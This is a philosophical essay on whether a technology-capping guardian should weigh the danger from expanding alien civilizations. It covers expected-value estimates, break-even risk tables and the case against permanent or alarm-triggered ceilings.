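The numbers in debates about space are large enough for this to matter. Naudé cites an estimate that about 10³⁸ potential human lives are lost for every century we delay colonizing our local supercluster of galaxies. Suppose a guardian accepts that figure and thinks a certain telescope has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of preventing an alien attack that would delay colonization by a century. The telescope is then worth 10¹⁸ lives, more than 100 million times the present population of the world. By this reasoning, the guardian should build it even if doing so killed everyone alive,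 as long as someone could still colonize the supercluster afterwards.

Such a guardian would also be easy to manipulate. People who wanted the ceiling lifted could describe an alien threat that only advanced technology could stop. If the guardian doubted them, they could add more victims to the story. People who wanted the ceiling kept could reply with a story about even crueler aliens who punish any planet that lifts its ceiling. With no evidence for either story, the guardian's decision would depend on which side had claimed more victims.

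So the builders are right not to let a guardian act on every conceivable threat in proportion to its imagined size. Whether the danger from expanders is too speculative to act on depends on how likely it is.

### The risk per century

In the slower scenario from Hanson and colleagues, 1 percent of new expanding civilizations meet another within 19 million years (190,000 centuries), an average risk of about 5 in 100 million per century. In the faster scenario, 1 percent meet another within 6 million years, an average risk of about 17 in 100 million per century.

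The risk seems to be nearly constant, so these averages are probably not distorted by early meetings clustering at the end of the period. If each scenario's average rate held constant, a quarter of civilizations would meet another within about 540 million years in the slower scenario and about 170 million in the faster one. The published figures are 488 million and 188 million.

A ceiling that lasts 10,000 years adds 10,000 years to the period in which humanity is too weak to defend itself. At these rates, the chance that an expander arrives during the extra time is roughly 5 to 17 in a million.

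The true figure is probably lower, for three reasons. A civilization that stays at home waits about twice as long as one that expands, which cuts the risk roughly in half. The model may be wrong. The ceiling also does no harm if an uncapped humanity would have lost anyway. If the model has an even chance of being right and the ceiling decides the outcome in one case out of five, the risk falls from 17 in a million to 1.7 in a million.

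The lack of any visible expansion may matter more than any of these considerations. If an expansion is under way but can't be seen yet, its light hasn't reached Earth, and its ships must be farther behind. Ships travelling at half the speed of light could arrive within the next million years only if they started less than about 1 million light-years away. At three quarters of the speed of light, the limit is about 3 million light-years. The larger region contains the Milky Way, Andromeda and some small galaxies.

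Expanders are very unlikely to start so close. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each one ends up with at least 100,000 galaxies of average size, and they count the Milky Way as about 1,000 average galaxies. On those figures, the Milky Way has at most about a 1 percent chance of ever producing an expander, spread over many billions of years. In any particular 10,000 years, the chance is around one in 100 million, or a few times that if Andromeda is included. The range of 5 to 17 in a million is therefore hundreds of times too high, unless astronomers could be looking at an expansion without recognizing it.

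### How much must a ceiling prevent?

A ceiling breaks even on survival if it prevents as much risk as it adds. At the highest of these figures, a 10,000-year ceiling breaks even if it lowers the chance that people destroy themselves by 17 in a million.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Ord's *The Precipice* gives his estimate of the total existential risk over the next 100 years as one in six. A ceiling that removed one ten-thousandth of that risk would break even. Ord's figure includes risks that a ceiling wouldn't reduce, and many people would put the total much lower. But even if the total were one in a thousand, the ceiling would need to remove less than 2 percent of it to break even.

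However, the ceiling has to reduce the risk, not merely postpone it. Suppose the forbidden technology has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity whenever people first build it. If a ceiling lasts 10,000 years and people learn nothing in that time, the chance is still 10 percent, and the ceiling has only added to the danger from aliens. If people use the time to make the technology safer, they need only lower the chance to about 9.998 percent to make up for that added danger, which would be a very small improvement for 10,000 years of work.

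The table shows how the answer changes with how long the ceiling lasts. The figures are deliberately high because they assume that the model is right and that the ceiling decides the outcome every time. The first three rows use the meeting rates above. The last row uses the longer arrival times for a civilization that stays at home, and covers the period until Earth can no longer support complex life.

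| Length of the ceiling | Added risk from expanders | Share of a one-in-six risk it must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 1 to 3 in 10 million | At most 2 millionths |
| 10,000 years | 5 to 17 in a million | At most one ten-thousandth |
| 1 million years | 5 to 17 in 10,000 | At most 1 percent |
| Permanent | About 25 to 50 percent | More than all of it |

Delay also means losing galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. Ord estimates this loss at about one part in five billion of humanity's potential each year, and he doesn't think it justifies a rush to reach the stars. Over 10,000 years it comes to 2 parts in a million, close to the discounted figure of 1.7 in a million for aliens. Anyone who agrees with Ord that the loss from expansion is too small to justify hurrying should say the same about the loss to aliens. By his figure, removing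 one percentage point of existential risk would make up for 50 million years of delay.

### When nobody can lift the ceiling

Under a permanent ceiling, the probability of danger is no longer tiny. If the model is right, the chance that an expander arrives while Earth is still habitable is between a quarter and a half. If the model has an even chance of being right, and half of all arrivals are hostile in a way that an uncapped humanity could have resisted, the added risk is 6 to 12 percent. Even if the model has only a 1 percent chance of being right, the added risk is more than one in a thousand, which is far too high to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging.

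Bostrom's advice to leave the problem to future generations also fails here, because it assumes they will be able to act, which people under a permanent ceiling never could. The present generation can act now by refusing to build a ceiling that nobody can lift.

Bostrom reasons the same way about a different slow disaster, in which evolution gradually destroys what people value. He says it matters for policy today, even though it would take a very long time, because near-term choices may put humanity on a path it can't leave. Imposing a permanent technological ceiling would be one of those choices.

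Still, fear of aliens may change few minds about permanent ceilings. People who care a great deal about the distant future already have a reason to reject a ceiling, since it would prevent most of what humanity could become even if aliens never arrived, and those who care little about that future won't worry much about an arrival in 500 million years.

The danger matters most to someone who wants humanity to last for billions of years but doesn't mind if it never grows. They might favor a ceiling high enough for people to protect Earth from the aging sun and live there contentedly. That plan has no obvious flaw if humanity is alone, but if expanding civilizations exist, it fails unless they are kind or the guardian can hold them off.

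### Watching is cheap, but an emergency release may not be

One reply to the objection is that a guardian needn't believe in aliens to take a few precautions. It could keep watching the sky and make sure somebody can lift the ceiling.

Watching for expanding civilizations takes little extra effort, since astronomers would want most of the same surveys anyway, and looking for altered galaxies doesn't require anyone to run a program from an alien message. But a watch adds little safety during a ceiling that lasts only a short time. If an expansion is hundreds of millions of years away, starting the search 10,000 years late makes almost no difference. The watch is mainly useful against a much closer threat, which would also leave people the least time to respond.

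Letting the guardian lift the ceiling in an emergency could add much more risk than it removes. Suppose an alarm for detecting aliens has a one in a million chance each year of lifting the ceiling by mistake. Over 10,000 years, the chance of a mistake is about 1 percent. If the technology released has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, the alarm adds a risk of 1,000 in a million to guard against a risk of 5 to 17 in a million. The added risk is 60 to 200 times the risk removed, even if the alarm works every time aliens come.

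A fixed end date avoids this problem because it needs no alarm that a fault or a fraud could set off. For a ceiling of a few centuries, the builders could reasonably include an end date and leave out the alien alarm. A permanent ceiling has no end date, and an alarm like this one would almost certainly misfire before an expander arrived, as would the trigger for a guardian's reserve.

A better reason to keep a ceiling reversible is that its builders may have made a mistake. They may have banned something harmless or necessary, or given the guardian goals that people later regret. These errors are far more likely than an invasion in the next few thousand years, and a way to correct them would also let people respond to aliens if they ever saw any. But it would have to be a slow, careful procedure that an alarm could not start.

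### Can a guardian pick and choose among speculative dangers?

A second reply is that the builders are being inconsistent. They want to cap technology because of disasters that have never happened, including some from inventions that nobody has thought of yet. If speculative risks can justify the ceiling, the builders can't dismiss the threat from aliens merely because it is speculative.

Bostrom's 2002 survey supports this up to a point. He says that a danger counts as a risk if there is some chance of it given what people know, even if they later learn that it was impossible. Some scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. It couldn't have, but they were right to treat this as a risk until they knew better. Bostrom also includes the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody might shut down. He admits that this may look frivolous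 beside nuclear war, but insists on judging it by the arguments rather than by how strange it sounds.

Two dangers judged by the same standard can still deserve different weight. There is direct evidence that engineered diseases could be terrible. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. Nobody has comparable evidence of even one alien civilization. Bostrom applies one method to all of these dangers and reaches very different estimates. He thinks it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and he attributes most of that risk to human activity, but he calls death by aliens highly unlikely in the near future.

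The guardian can consistently give aliens little weight for the next few centuries. The charge of inconsistency is much harder to answer if the guardian's builders want a permanent ceiling because of some unknown invention that might appear at any time in the next billion years. They have no more evidence for that invention than for a hostile expanding civilization, so they can't consistently count only the invention over that period.

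The same demand applies to people who cite aliens as a reason to hurry. They can't ask a guardian to prepare for a civilization nobody has seen and then dismiss engineered plagues as science fiction.

### Hanson's prediction of denial

Hanson expects authorities to treat the matter less fairly than this. He writes in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that an encounter perhaps a billion years away may carry little weight against immediate concerns. He suggests that rulers who have banned expansion might find it easier "to slip into denial" and stress that there is no solid proof that expanding aliens will ever exist.

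They would have a motive, since by Hanson's account independent colonies would lower the status of whoever ran the central government. A guardian could have the same bias without caring about status, because evidence of an approaching expander would be an argument for allowing some of the technologies that a guardian such as Goertzel's AI Nanny has to prevent.

But predicting that rulers would deny the danger isn't evidence that it's real. Rulers with these motives would stress the lack of proof whether or not aliens were coming, and if none were coming, they would be right. Hanson says that humanity's early appearance in the universe shows that expanders exist, a much stronger claim than the disputed evidence supports. A government that plans to lift its ban in 200 years may also be sensible, rather than in denial, to worry about other things first.

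His prediction is more useful as advice about who should judge the evidence. A government or guardian that would lose power if the ceiling were lifted shouldn't decide alone whether astronomers have found signs of a threat. The builders could give independent astronomers their own telescopes and the right to publish what they see. This would cost very little and would also help with ordinary disputes about the ceiling.

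Waiting for proof could also mean waiting forever. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018), a paper on whether people should send messages to aliens, argues that the risk of sending them is undecidable in the mathematical sense, meaning that no general procedure could settle it. A ban on messages therefore can't be justified solely by the need for more information. The paper describes three ways to decide anyway. People can assume contact would be harmful, assume it would be beneficial, or stay neutral and keep both listening and sending until one succeeds.

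A guardian could take a similarly neutral position on expanders, keeping a temporary ceiling while it watched and changing the plan if it found something. The undecidability argument concerns only general methods for predicting what contact would bring, and people would still learn a great deal from one clear sighting of an approaching front. But the argument does mean that a long period without proof shouldn't reassure anyone enough to make a ceiling permanent.

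### What expected value and its critics recommend

A guardian that maximized expected value would accept a temporary ceiling if it made new technology even slightly safer. It would watch the sky, because watching takes few resources, but leave out any alarm that was more likely to fail than to help. It would reject a permanent ceiling, mostly because of the future people would lose even if there were no aliens.

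Critics of fanaticism should agree with most of this, because the comparison doesn't depend on enormous values. Aliens and runaway technology would both destroy humanity's future, so its value cancels out whether it contains 10¹⁰ lives or 10³⁸, and only the probability of each threat matters.

They would disagree about much smaller risks. Some critics would limit how much any outcome can count, which would stop people from frightening the guardian by claiming ever larger stakes. Others would have the guardian ignore any probability below some threshold, say one in a million. Under that rule, a 200-year ceiling adds too little danger to consider, and so does a 10,000-year ceiling if the sky is as empty as it looks. The danger from a permanent ceiling is far above the threshold unless the model is almost certainly wrong.

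The threshold rule is flawed for renewable ceilings. In the slower scenario, a civilization that stays at home faces a risk of alien arrival of only about 2.6 in 100 million per century. A guardian that renewed its ceiling every century and ignored any risk below one in a million would ignore aliens at every renewal. Yet after ten million renewals, or a billion years, the total chance of an arrival would have reached about a quarter. To avoid this, the guardian would have to apply the threshold to the whole series of renewals it expected to make.
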